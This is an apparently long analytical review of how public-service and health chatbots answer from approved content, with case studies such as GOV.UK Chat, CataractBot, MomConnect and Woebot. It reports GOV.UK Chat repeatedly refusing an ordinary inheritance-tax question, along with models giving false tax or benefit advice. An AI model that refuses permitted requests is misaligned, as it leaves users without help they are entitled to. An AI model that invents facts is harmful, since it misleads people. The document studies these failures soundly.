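The means are well below the medians because a minority of replies had very low scores. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96, a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.33. A model that scored 0.96 on 84% of questions and zero on the rest would have nearly the same figures. In one serious error reported by the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could have led a parent to go to court unnecessarily. In another, Qwen3 32B generated a reply to a pregnant woman that incorrectly listed a maternity grant as available in Scotland.

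The models almost never declined to answer. The software that detected abstentions mistakenly flagged about one valid reply in 150, so most of the abstention rates in the table could be due to these errors.

Giving the models three sample answers to imitate made six of them write shorter answers, and five of those six then scored lower. The Open Data Institute interprets this to mean that models asked to be concise don't prioritize GOV.UK information. The data don't establish this, since a shorter answer may score lower because it leaves out facts that the reference contains.

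The scores look too high. Even with perfect recall, an F1 of 0.87 requires a precision of about 0.77. If a typical reference answer had 12 facts, Claude 4.5 Haiku's reply would make about 29 claims, and the judge would have to find support for 22 of them in an answer with only 12 facts. This calculation is rough because it combines averages, but either the replies repeated the same facts in different words, or the judge accepted claims that the reference didn't contain. Majithia and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that the judge agreed closely with people. Llama 3.1 8B's score may also be too high, since it was judging itself.

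The three-point gap between GOV.UK Chat's 90% and the best model's F1 of 0.87 doesn't show how much the approved collection adds, because the two figures measure different things. GOV.UK Chat's figure is the share of whole answers that met every standard, while F1 gives partial credit. If every reply matched nine of ten reference facts and made one false claim, F1 would be 0.90, but accuracy under GOV.UK Chat's standard would be zero. A reply with all ten facts and five more that are true and useful, but absent from the reference, would have an F1 of 0.80 and could still count as accurate.

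The questions and judges also differed. Real users put questions to GOV.UK Chat, and experts assessed some of the answers. In CitizenQuery-UK, a model wrote both the questions and the reference answers, and a small model judged the responses.

The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but its post gives no figures for those assistants. To measure what the collection adds, researchers would need to ask the same model the same real questions with and without the retrieved passages, and have experts assess the answers without knowing which was which.

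### Checking a reply against its sources

GOV.UK Chat's output guardrail looks for unwanted kinds of content. A second layer can also compare the reply with its sources before the system sends it. Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health*, built such a layer for a chatbot that explains a manual on living with schizophrenia. The manual has about 12,000 words in 28 sections. GPT-4 sees a short description of each section and requests the ones it needs. The process then continues as follows:

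1. GPT-4 drafts a reply and cites the sections that support it.
2. Three judges read the draft. Each is a call to GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, with its own instructions. One compares the draft with the cited section, one looks for claims without a citation, and one checks the tone and whether the chatbot has taken on a role such as therapist.
3. If any of them objects, judges that use GPT-4 review the draft and give reasons.
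4. If a GPT-4 judge rejects the draft, another call to the model edits it. A milder warning lets the draft through unchanged.
5. In either case, the chatbot receives the criticism, so that it is less likely to repeat the error later in the conversation.

The researchers used several judges because the models' verdicts agreed better with people's when each judge had a narrow task.

To test the layer, they started from three conversations in which the chatbot had begun to stray from its role. GPT-4 then played a user who tried to draw the chatbot further into giving advice on social activism, social interaction or diet. With the layer on, 29 of 36 replies scored at least 3 out of 4 for compliance, compared with 3 of 36 with it off. The paper's abstract gives the threshold as 2, but in the individual scores, 30 replies reached that level with the layer on and 8 with it off, which is still a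 large difference.

A reply could score highly without staying within the manual. It got 4 points if the section it cited supported it, but also if it made unsupported claims, admitted that they had no source and told the user to verify them. Waaler and colleagues had considered allowing only supported statements but found this too restrictive. The test therefore shows that the chatbot became much more open about going beyond its sources, but is weaker evidence of how often it did so.

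The layer also has to let good replies through. On ten ordinary questions about schizophrenia, it flagged two replies, and most raters agreed both times. That is encouraging, but ten questions are far too few to estimate how often it would flag good replies. The 36 replies came from only nine conversations, no patients took part, and the researchers had tuned the judges on scenarios similar to those in the test.

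Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and a check blocks 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 good ones. The system then sends 875 replies, of which 20, or 2.3%, contain an error, down from 10% without the check. But 45 users have lost a good answer. A tester from the consumer organisation Which? ran into this kind of check when asking GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax. The chatbot refused twice, then reported that its reply didn't meet the content guidelines because it might be unclear, misleading or a form of professional advice. Rephrasing the question didn't help.

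### Errors that remain

If the search retrieves the wrong passage, the model can summarise it faithfully and still mislead the user. Checking the reply against that passage won't reveal the error, because the two match. Waaler and colleagues found that retrieval may fail when an answer is spread over several sections or when the question's wording differs a lot from the section descriptions. If a search found each necessary passage 95% of the time, independently, it would find all the passages for a three-passage question about 86% of the time. Developers can find these errors by testing the search separately, on questions whose correct pages they already know.

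The model can also misread the right passage, often by applying a rule without all its conditions. LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back a heating payment. The chatbot answered "No", but the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, and LITRG hadn't said whether the person had any other income. The reply went on to suggest checking this, but a hurried reader might stop at the first sentence. A better reply would have begun with the condition or asked about other income.

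Developers can't always tell from a wrong reply alone whether the search missed the relevant page or the model misread it. When LITRG asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot replied that no capital gains tax would arise. But tax may be due, because the law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value. Either error could have caused this reply. Developers need to see which passages the model received, because a missed page calls for a better search, while a misreading calls for better instructions or a better model.

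Unsupported additions come from the model's training. Some are plainly wrong, such as a reply that exercise cures depression when the source says it can help regulate mood. Others are harder to classify. The schizophrenia manual recommends a healthy diet without defining one, so a reply that recommends vegetables goes beyond the text, though few doctors would object. Allowing such harmless additions means trusting a model to recognise them, and Waaler and colleagues point out that common misconceptions can look like basic facts. Links help users find additions only if they read the linked page and notice that the claim is missing.

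An answer can leave the user worse off by omitting information, even if every sentence in it is true. Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income. The reply gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, and that new digital reporting rules had come into force in April 2026. When the tester asked about those rules, the chatbot explained them in detail, so the collection did contain the guidance.

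Omissions are hard to check for because a judge that sees only the reply and the retrieved passages can't detect what the search missed. Developers can instead write test questions and list the facts each answer must contain. In live use, users have to check the answers themselves. According to Which?, taxpayers who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty. They are unlikely to avoid a penalty by blaming the chatbot, because the app repeatedly tells them to check the official guidance.

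## Questions the approved content does not answer

An approved library can't help a user whose question it doesn't cover, however carefully experts have checked it. Operators can add more replies, but each new reply tends to help fewer users than the one before.

### Why coverage grows slowly

In many collections, a few items are very common and a great many are rare. Zipf's law describes one such pattern. If we rank the kinds of question from the commonest down, the law makes the frequency of the kind at rank k proportional to 1/k^s. With an exponent s of 1, people ask the second commonest question half as often as the commonest, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. A library that answers the m commonest of N kinds then has

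coverage = H_m ÷ H_N, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

H_n is roughly the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58, so it rises very slowly. For a million kinds of question, H_N is about 14.4.

| Replies in the library | H_m | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.19 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 68% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of approved replies adds 16 percentage points to the share of questions covered. If experts need 20 minutes to write and check a reply, the first 100 replies take 33 hours and cover 36% of questions. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 replies takes another 3,000 hours and adds 16 points.

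Real services may differ a lot from this example. With an exponent of 1.2, the same three libraries would cover 68%, 82% and 91%. A narrow subject also helps, which favours a chatbot for one operation over a chatbot for all of medicine. If people ask only 10,000 kinds of question and the exponent is 1, 100 replies cover 53% and 1,000 cover 76%.

The calculation also depends on experts answering the most common questions first, which requires knowing what they are. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *What Are People Asking About COVID-19?*, collected 1,690 questions from 13 sources and grouped them into 207 clusters. Many questions that came up in several sources had no answer on any FAQ page of a reputable body such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A library built from those pages would have missed some common questions as well as rare ones. Gretz and colleagues report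 that VIRA's developers drew their first intents from Twitter and from audience questions at public Zoom forums as well as from FAQ pages.

### Estimating what a log has missed

Once a service is running, its log of questions gives an estimate of how much is still missing. The method is called the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) states it as follows:

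chance that the next question is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ questions logged

If staff sort 1,000 logged questions by kind and find 180 kinds that came up only once, the chance that the next question will be of a kind not yet in the log is about 180 ÷ 1,000, or 18%.

This works because the next question should be much like one picked at random from the 1,000 in the log and treated as if it had arrived last. That question would have been new only if no other question in the log was of the same kind, which is true of 180 of the 1,000. The chance that the next question is new should therefore be about 18%.

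Luck has a limited effect on a log of this size. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a theorem showing that, if the questions are independent, there is at most a 5% chance that the true share of unseen questions is more than about 5.5 percentage points above its average across logs of 1,000 questions. How staff sort the questions is a bigger source of error. If they treat "Can I wash my hair?" and "Can I shower?" as different kinds, they will count more kinds that appear only once and get a higher estimate. The estimate also assumes that people will keep asking the same mix of questions, which fails when a new virus variant appears or the law changes.

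The 18% is the chance that the next question is of a kind missing from the log. It equals the chance that the library lacks an adequate reply only if experts have written one for every kind of question in the log and for no other kind. If some logged kinds still lack an adequate reply, more than 18% of the next questions may go unanswered.

An extension called the Good–Toulmin estimate predicts how many new kinds will turn up in a further batch of questions. If the batch is t times as large as the log, with t no more than 1, and Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ are the numbers of kinds seen once, twice and three times, the estimate is

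new kinds ≈ tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

If 60 kinds of question appeared twice and 30 appeared three times, another 500 questions would add approximately 90 − 15 + 4 = 79 new kinds, ignoring the smaller terms. An operator can use this to estimate how many replies the experts will have to write.

A service can also use these estimates to check whether the Zipf example fits its users. With a million kinds of question and an exponent of 1, a log of 1,000 questions would contain about 625 kinds that appear only once. If a service finds only 180, its users repeat questions much more often than in the example, and its library will cover more of their questions than the table indicates.

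### Setting the match threshold

A system can't determine for certain whether its library covers a question, so it answers only if the best match scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks wrong answers, but also some right ones.

Researchers show this trade-off with a risk–coverage curve. "Coverage" here is the share of questions the system answers, whether or not the library holds an adequate reply, so "answer rate" is a clearer name. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The figures below are invented, for a system that receives 1,000 questions.

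| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Answer rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 620 | 380 | 100% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 800 | 600 | 200 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 650 | 560 | 90 | 65% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 480 | 450 | 30 | 48% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 250 | 245 | 5 | 25% | 2% |

The first increase in the threshold is well worth making, since it prevents 180 wrong answers and withholds only 20 right ones. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 prevents 60 wrong answers and withholds 110 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly twice as much harm as a right one does good. For the last increase, a wrong answer would have to do about eight times as much harm as a right one does good. No threshold is correct for every service, because the choice depends on how bad an operator considers an unanswered question to be.

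No threshold can produce more than 620 right answers in this example. To get more, the operator needs either a larger library or a better matching model. A better model gives fewer wrong answers at any given answer rate.

Operators should plot the curve from real messages, including ones the library doesn't cover. If the library answers every test question, the test leaves out the errors the threshold is mainly meant to prevent.

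### Cancer questions in Japan

In a Japanese experiment, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao compared how chatbots handled questions that an official collection did and did not cover (*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, 2025). They built six chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Two drew on the Cancer Information Service, a website run by Japan's National Cancer Center and written and reviewed by medical professionals. Two drew on Google results, and two had no documents.

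The researchers asked each chatbot 62 questions in Japanese. The official website covered 31 of them. The other 31, which the researchers confirmed it didn't cover, came from common concerns on Yahoo! Answers, a public forum. In every prompt, the researchers told the model to admit when it didn't know. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information or unsupported claims that could cause medical harm.

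| Source and model | Covered: answered | Covered: hallucinated | Not covered: answered | Not covered: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, GPT-4 | 22 (71%) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Official, GPT-3.5 | 30 (97%) | 2 (6%) | 0 | – |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 16 (52%) | 6 (19%) |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 22 (71%) | 11 (35%) |
| None, GPT-4 | 31 (100%) | 12 (39%) | 31 (100%) | 11 (35%) |
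| None, GPT-3.5 | 31 (100%) | 15 (48%) | 31 (100%) | 10 (32%) |

Hallucination rates calculated over all 31 questions, including those a chatbot declined, make the Google chatbots look safer than they were. On the questions that the official website didn't cover, GPT-4 with Google results hallucinated in 6 of the 16 answers it gave (38%), and GPT-3.5 with Google results in 11 of 22 (50%). Without any documents, the rates were 35% for GPT-4 and 32% for GPT-3.5. Searching the web therefore didn't make the answers more reliable, and it reduced hallucinations only when it led the chatbot to decline.

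Some of the questions invited a false answer. Three of the six chatbots named turkey tail when asked which mushroom was most effective against cancer, though there is no good evidence for this. When asked for a hospital in a particular part of Sapporo, the chatbots without documents listed one that doesn't exist.

The chatbots limited to official content declined all 31 questions that content did not cover, as an operator would want. But GPT-4 also declined 9 of the 31 questions that the website did cover. Nishisako and colleagues suspect errors in the search or in how they structured the documents. GPT-3.5, with the same documents, declined only one of the covered questions but hallucinated twice. Choosing between the two involves the same trade-off as setting the threshold, although neither chatbot had a numerical threshold.

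Since GPT-4 gave only 22 answers from official content, its true hallucination rate could still be as high as 13%. The researchers chose the even split between covered and uncovered questions, so it doesn't measure how many real questions the website answers. One author classified most of the replies alone and consulted a second on the doubtful ones. The tests ran in 2024, so the models are now old. Newer models probably hallucinate less without documents, which would narrow the gap, but even a better model can't supply official advice on subjects the website doesn't cover.

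### Matching mothers' questions to approved messages

Some services use unanswered questions to decide what to write next. MomConnect, which South Africa's National Department of Health launched in 2014, sends health information by text message and WhatsApp to pregnant women and new mothers, who can also ask questions. *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa* (Verma, 2022) describes a help desk of three people that received more than 1,200 messages a day at peak times. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves each operator at most 72 seconds per message. The operators searched a list of standard replies by hand and passed a question to a midwife if none fitted.

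IDinsight, a non-profit research organisation, built Ask-a-Question to automate the search. Health professionals vet short messages, called content cards, and the government approves them. Software compares a mother's question with the cards and returns the best matches. If they don't help, she can send her question to the help desk. If a separate check finds signs of an emergency, her message gets priority at the desk and she is directed to contact her nearest medical provider.

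In 2022 tests on past conversations, the right message was among the top five matches about 65% of the time, above the 50% minimum set by the organisation running the helpline. If the 65% held for all 1,200 messages on a peak day, about 420 would still need a person, or 140 per operator. That would greatly reduce the operators' work, though mothers would have to read up to five messages to find the right one.

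Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* gives a more recent figure of 83% for matching accuracy. It doesn't specify whether the right message had to be first or just among the top five, so this figure may not be comparable with the earlier 65%. It also reports more than 880,000 questions by 2025. At 83% accuracy, about 150,000 of them would not have been matched to the right message. *AI-Powered Personalisation at Scale* (2026), an abstract from the same organisation, gives a lower total of more than 600,000 questions by May 2025.

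Both sources report that urgency detection is 85% accurate, but neither gives the share of urgent messages that the system flags. The accuracy figure means little without that share. About 100,000 urgent questions needed a person by May 2025, or 11% to 17% of the total, depending on which total is right. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore be 83% to 89% accurate.

Ravinutala (2024), in *Why "Ask A Question"?*, argues that sending the cards unchanged guarantees both zero hallucinations and no misleading responses. The design does rule out hallucinations, but the system can still mislead users by selecting the wrong card. Operators can also change one setting to turn on summaries written by a language model, which removes the guarantee against hallucinations.

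A dashboard is the more useful feature for coverage. It highlights missing content and emerging topics and summarises users' complaints about individual cards, so staff can see which cards to write or correct next. But the sources don't report how much coverage has grown as a result.

### CataractBot's clinicians

CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, provides better evidence of how a collection grows. It answers questions from cataract surgery patients and their attendants, the relatives who look after them. GPT-4 writes a reply from the hospital's documents, or the system sends "I don't know". The user sees the reply at once, marked as unverified, and a doctor or patient coordinator then checks it. If they send a correction, GPT-4 merges it with the first reply. Each evening a senior surgeon decides which corrected answers to add to the knowledge base, and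 the system adds them overnight.

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports on 318 users who sent CataractBot 1,992 messages over 24 weeks. The bot replied "I don't know" to 9.3% of medical questions and 23.3% of questions about logistics, such as appointments and insurance.

Gaps in the knowledge base caused only 37.5% of CataractBot's "I don't know" replies. Another 29% concerned an individual patient, and 22% followed an unclear or incomplete question. Experts can fill these gaps by writing more, but a general document can't include details such as when a particular patient should arrive for surgery. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest connecting the chatbot to the hospital's records, although this raises privacy concerns. Some users were also refused more often than others. CataractBot replied "I don't know" to 19% of questions in Indian languages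 and 27% of voice messages, because of errors in translation and transcription. The people who asked these questions may also find it hardest to get answers elsewhere.

During the study, the surgeon approved 205 additions. The share of replies that experts marked "accurate and complete" rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four, and "I don't know" replies fell by about 8 percentage points. The additions probably caused much of this improvement, but the study had no comparison group. Users may have asked easier questions later, or busy experts may have become quicker to approve replies.

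The experts took an average of 160 minutes to check a reply, although the checking itself was quick. A doctor in an earlier pilot with 49 patients and attendants put it at 15 to 20 seconds per answer (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024, *CataractBot*). At that speed, checking the roughly 1,800 replies in the larger study would take between 7 and 10 hours. Some 300 replies also needed corrections, which took about a minute and a half each and add about 8 hours. Seven experts shared this work over nearly six months, so the delay came from waiting for a surgeon to leave the operating theatre and look at a phone. One attendant in the pilot pointed out that an answer that took two hours was useless when the question was about eye drops due every two hours.

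The experts also left 25% of the logistical questions unchecked, but only about 1% of the medical ones. Many of the logistical questions arrived in a rush on the day before surgery, and answering one patient's question about arrival times did not reduce the next day's work.

As the knowledge base grew, it became less consistent. One doctor approved washing the hair 10 days after surgery and another preferred two weeks. Both answers went into the knowledge base, and CataractBot then gave "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10–14 days". In the pilot, the surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and three users received it before staff fixed the error. More content therefore improves coverage only if somebody compares each addition with the existing content.

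### What to do when nothing fits

A fallback reply can direct the user to help as well as decline to answer. Asked about hospitals in Sapporo, two chatbots replied only that their text had no information on them, while a third added that a cancer support centre could help to find one. Across the Japanese study, only 18 of the 116 refusals included such extra information. Adding an approved phone number or link to every refusal would take very little work.

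Experts can also write approved replies to predictable questions that have no good answer. For example, a reply explaining that there is no good evidence for treating cancer with mushrooms would help users more than a refusal. Nishisako and colleagues propose standard replies for such cases.

If the question is unclear, the system can ask what the user means, as GOV.UK Chat does, though it then has to understand the reply. Doctors using CataractBot sometimes asked a patient for an identification number, but the chatbot couldn't connect the patient's answer with the earlier question and replied "I don't know" again.

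A system can also offer a menu of possible matches, and VIRA and Ask-a-Question both do something similar. Jacaranda Health's *How Our Messages Remain Equitable and Relevant for Mums at Scale* describes a trial in which mothers could pick their symptoms from a list, but most either asked their question again or ignored the list. The organisation switched to a single reply matched to the mother's intent, followed by the question "Did this answer your question?"

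Passing the question to a person gives the best answer if someone is available. MomConnect has a staffed desk for this. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) tested a weaker arrangement with community health workers in Rajasthan, India. Their chatbot answered from government handbooks and sent 264 questions it couldn't answer to 15 nurse-midwives, who had other jobs and weren't paid for taking part. The system sent a reply only after at least three of them agreed, which happened for only 19 questions (7%). The replies took an average of 59 hours, and by then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

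The last option is to let the model generate an answer. This is the riskiest fallback because it removes the limit on questions that have no approved answer. The Japanese results on uncovered questions are a warning, even allowing for the age of the models. An operator who chooses this option should at least label generated replies as unapproved and exclude subjects such as doses and emergencies.

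### How much harm does a refusal do?

Users who get no answer may look for one in other places. In the CataractBot pilot, Ramjee and colleagues found that people who received "I don't know" turned to Google, friends and family. Today many would ask an unrestricted chatbot. The operator would record a safe refusal even if the user then found a false answer elsewhere.

The Japanese figures give a rough idea of when this would matter. GPT-4 gave hallucinated answers to 6 of 31 uncovered questions with Google results and to 11 of 31 without any documents. An operator choosing between declining such questions and falling back on Google results would need to know how many of the people it turned away would ask the unrestricted model. If all of them did, declining would lead to 11 hallucinated answers instead of 6. The two policies would break even if about 55% (6 in 11) did, and declining would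 lead to fewer hallucinated answers below that share. With so few questions, the break-even point is very uncertain, and newer models would change it.

Turning to another source can sometimes help. GPT-4, given no documents, answered 20 of those 31 questions without hallucinating, so some users would have found help that the official chatbot couldn't give. But five participants in the CataractBot pilot relied on it entirely, because they weren't used to searching online and knew nobody who had had the operation. A refusal could leave them with no information until their next appointment.

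Nobody appears to have measured the overall harm from leaving these questions unanswered. The CataractBot and ASHABot studies report where some users looked next, but not whether what they found was correct or what they did with it. Nishisako and colleagues' study included no patients. *AI-Powered Personalisation at Scale* reports health outcomes, including 96% attendance at antenatal care among mothers engaged with MomConnect, compared with 76% nationally. But the programme registers mothers at their first antenatal visit, so they had already attended at least once, and the figures don't separate mothers who got an answer from those who didn't.

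An operator could learn a good deal from a fairly simple trial. When the approved content does not answer a user's low-risk question, software would randomly give the user a plain refusal, a referral or a labelled generated answer. Staff would ask users a day or two later where else they had looked and what they had decided to do.

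## What users notice and prefer

Researchers have measured chatbots' effects on users in four main ways. Satisfaction is how much users liked the service, and trust is how far they are willing to rely on it. Comprehension is whether they understood what they read. Outcome is what happened to them afterwards, such as whether they stopped smoking. A user may like, trust and understand a reply and still be harmed because it is wrong.

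### Two versions of Woebot

Woebot is a chatbot that leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question their negative thoughts. Writers and clinicians at its maker, Woebot Health, wrote its messages in advance. In October 2023 the company began a trial with 160 American adults who had never used Woebot, randomly assigning 81 to a version that generated text and 79 to a rules-based version. The two-week trial was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

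Both versions had the same features. Woebot asked how the user felt and why, summarized the problem, and asked whether the summary was right. It then offered an exercise, such as finding the distortion in a negative thought. In the generative version, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 powered most of these steps, and software checked both the user's messages and the model's replies.

| Measure (average, unless stated) | Rules-based | Generative |
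|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 24 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the chatbot after three days, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Bond at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems that users confirmed it had understood | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Exchanges | 342 | 267 |

The generative version understood users much better, but they were no more satisfied with it. One reason may be that misunderstandings were rare in both versions. The rules-based version misread 80 problems among 79 users, or about one per person in two weeks and 342 exchanges. It also asked users to confirm its reading, so they could correct it. Woebot Health suggests that asking for confirmation can come across as empathetic, and that the exercises don't need perfect understanding because they work on the user's own thoughts.

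Users also had nothing to compare their version with. When asked which version they had, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rules-based group were right. If everyone gave an answer, 66% of each group thought they had the generative version, as we would expect if nobody could tell. People who saw both versions side by side might well have preferred one.

The rules-based group may have had more exchanges because users were more engaged or because they had to repeat themselves. Engagement seems more likely to explain most of the gap, because the rules-based group had more sessions, while the length of each session was similar (about 27 exchanges, against 25 in the other group).

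Campellone and colleagues did not design the trial to detect differences between the versions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in satisfaction runs from about 1.5 points in favour of the generative version to 2.5 points in favour of the rules-based one, assuming that 73 people in each group rated their satisfaction, the same number as answered a final question about AI. That rules out a large difference but not a modest one. Woebot Health funded the trial and employed all 15 authors.

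The trial's model is long obsolete. A current model could hardly improve on 98% understanding, but it might write replies that users like more. The trial compared two versions of one structured programme, so it doesn't show how a scripted chatbot would compare with an open conversation. Staff found no rule violations in the 2,207 generated messages, which is reassuring about this design but doesn't prove that a breach would never happen.

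### QuitBot users wanted to ask questions

Woebot asks most of the questions. A script is more frustrating when users have their own questions, as the developers of QuitBot discovered. QuitBot helps people stop smoking through 42 days of two- to three-minute conversations with a character called Ellen. *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Bricker, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot trial of an early version that could interpret typed answers but couldn't answer questions.

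Many users grew fond of Ellen, a scripted chatbot. One wrote that she "was always there when I needed her." But users also complained about the limits of the script, and one wrote, "I could not ask questions and get real answers back." Users can therefore bond strongly with a scripted chatbot while being clearly dissatisfied with what it can do, and a single satisfaction score could hide both.

The developers responded by building a library of 11,000 question-and-answer pairs. They drew on counselling transcripts, had their clinical team write answers, and asked 32 people who wanted to quit for 2,000 more questions. They used GPT-3.5 to generate variations of existing questions and answers. If a user's question matches one in the library, QuitBot sends the stored answer. Otherwise, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 writes one, much as in Parlant's fluid mode.

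Users still have to wait until the end of the day's scripted conversation to ask questions, because Bricker and colleagues found no good way to return to the script after a digression. In a two-week test with 14 smokers, users liked the structured conversations but thought the free-form chat needed to understand their questions better.

### Office workers and the risks of sitting

Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, compared static text with two kinds of generated text. Three sources answered the same 20 questions in Chinese about the health risks of sitting at work:

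- A specialised chatbot retrieved passages from 68 guidelines and other vetted documents, and had instructions to answer only from them. Its developer had also fine-tuned it on about 1,200 question-and-answer pairs that two physicians had reviewed, and added safety filters.
- Doubao 1.6, a general Chinese model, had instructions to act as a cautious occupational health adviser but no documents.
- Two physicians assembled static answers from official health materials.

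Nine experts rated all 60 answers from 1 to 6 without knowing which source had produced them.

| Average expert rating | Specialised chatbot | Doubao | Static text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 5.07 | 4.17 | 5.13 |
| Safety | 5.23 | 3.96 | 5.22 |
| Usefulness | 5.03 | 5.01 | 3.41 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.98 | 5.02 | 3.04 |
| Completeness | 5.01 | 4.18 | 3.96 |
| Average of all five | 5.06 | 4.47 | 4.15 |

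The static text did not differ significantly from the specialised chatbot in accuracy or safety, but it scored well below both chatbots on usefulness and comprehensibility. The overall average gives usefulness the same weight as safety, so Doubao ranks above the static text even though the static text was safer and more accurate.

Two of Doubao's 20 answers got low safety scores from at least two experts. One reassured a worker about back pain that can have a serious cause, without explaining when to see a doctor. No expert gave a low safety score to any of the specialised chatbot's answers, but with only 20 answers, its true rate of low-scoring answers could still be as high as 14%.

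Part of Doubao's safety problem may come from the study's design. Zhang cut every answer off at 400 Chinese characters, and the specialised chatbot had instructions to stay within that limit. If Doubao had no such instruction, some of its answers may have lost their endings, where advice to see a doctor often appears. The two chatbots also used different underlying models, so the study can't separate the effect of the documents from the effects of the model, the extra training and the filters.

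The ratings are also strangely uniform. The specialised chatbot averaged 5.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.07. If the experts gave whole-number ratings, 179 of the 180 must have been 5s and the other a 6. Experts from three professions would rarely agree so closely about 20 answers, so the broad pattern deserves more weight than the exact figures.

Approved replies could still be helpful, even though the static text had low usefulness. The physicians reformatted that text from fact sheets and guidelines, which weren't written for conversation. A fairer test of selection would use replies that experts wrote for a chatbot, like those in VIRA's library.

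The experts also judged usefulness and comprehensibility on the workers' behalf. In a separate survey, 654 office workers tried the specialised chatbot for up to ten minutes. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it 3.86 for ease of use, 3.71 for usefulness, 3.66 for satisfaction and 3.57 for trust. They did not rate Doubao or the static text, so, as with GOV.UK Chat's user survey, these scores can't be compared with another system's. Researchers could test comprehension directly by giving workers different versions of an answer and then asking them what they should do according to it.

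### Trust and the effort of checking

People can't reliably tell whether an expert wrote a reply. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 people read responses to descriptions of problems in couple therapy, some written by 13 therapists and some by ChatGPT. The readers could rarely tell which were which, and generally rated ChatGPT's higher on key principles of therapy. They were judging single written responses, not receiving treatment, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT is a better therapist. But it suggests that users won't trust approved text more because of its wording alone. An operator who wants users to know that an expert has approved a reply has to label it.

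Users may also trust a chatbot because it seems competent. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helped voters compare political parties. Most interviewees knew something about the limitations of such systems, but few questioned what this one told them. One interviewee, who viewed AI negatively, took its recommendations at face value until reminded that they might be inaccurate.

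Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) surveyed 200 people for *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*. Those who had used both search engines and language models preferred search engines for high-stakes questions. They valued being able to see where information came from, but liked language models for their convenience and personalised answers.

Worledge and colleagues then measured what people gain and lose as a system moves from quoting to writing freely. They produced several kinds of answers to 480 questions, including a list of excerpts, an answer made mostly of quotations, a paraphrase, a condensed answer that added nothing to its sources, and an answer that could add new claims. Thirty-one paid raters judged how useful and fluent the answers seemed, and the researchers timed how long it took to verify a sentence against its citations.

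Answers seemed more useful and fluent but became harder to check as the model got more freedom. Checking a paraphrased sentence took over 40% longer than checking a quotation. When GPT-4 wrote an answer without documents and software added citations afterwards, checking took about three times as long. Worledge and colleagues also report that perceived usefulness rose by more than 200%. This can't refer to the raw three-point scale, where going from the worst score to the best is exactly a 200% increase. The order of the designs is therefore easier to interpret than the percentage.

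On medical questions, raters did not find answers more useful when the quotations were paraphrased, but they did when the quotations were condensed. For a question about how often to check blood sugar, the quoted answer strung together nine quotations, several of them about how to use the testing device, while the condensed answer had four sentences. This suggests raters wanted a shorter answer more than a reworded one. An expert can write a short reply in advance, so a selection system could provide much of this benefit without the model writing anything.

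The raters did not have to know whether an answer was correct. They found Google Gemini's answers about as useful as the condensed ones, although Gemini's citations fully supported only 15% of its sentences. These systems date from 2024, and newer ones may cite better, but usefulness ratings would still not reveal unsupported claims.

In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) measured trust and satisfaction in a randomised trial with 66 Farsi speakers. Each participant used one of three self-help chatbots for eight days, all of which used GPT-4o to generate text. The first moved through 12 fixed stages, the second had the same therapeutic material in a single prompt, and the third had no such material. In that order, trust averaged 3.1, 2.7 and 2.7 out of 5, and satisfaction averaged 3.6, 3.3 and 3.5. None of the differences was statistically significant.

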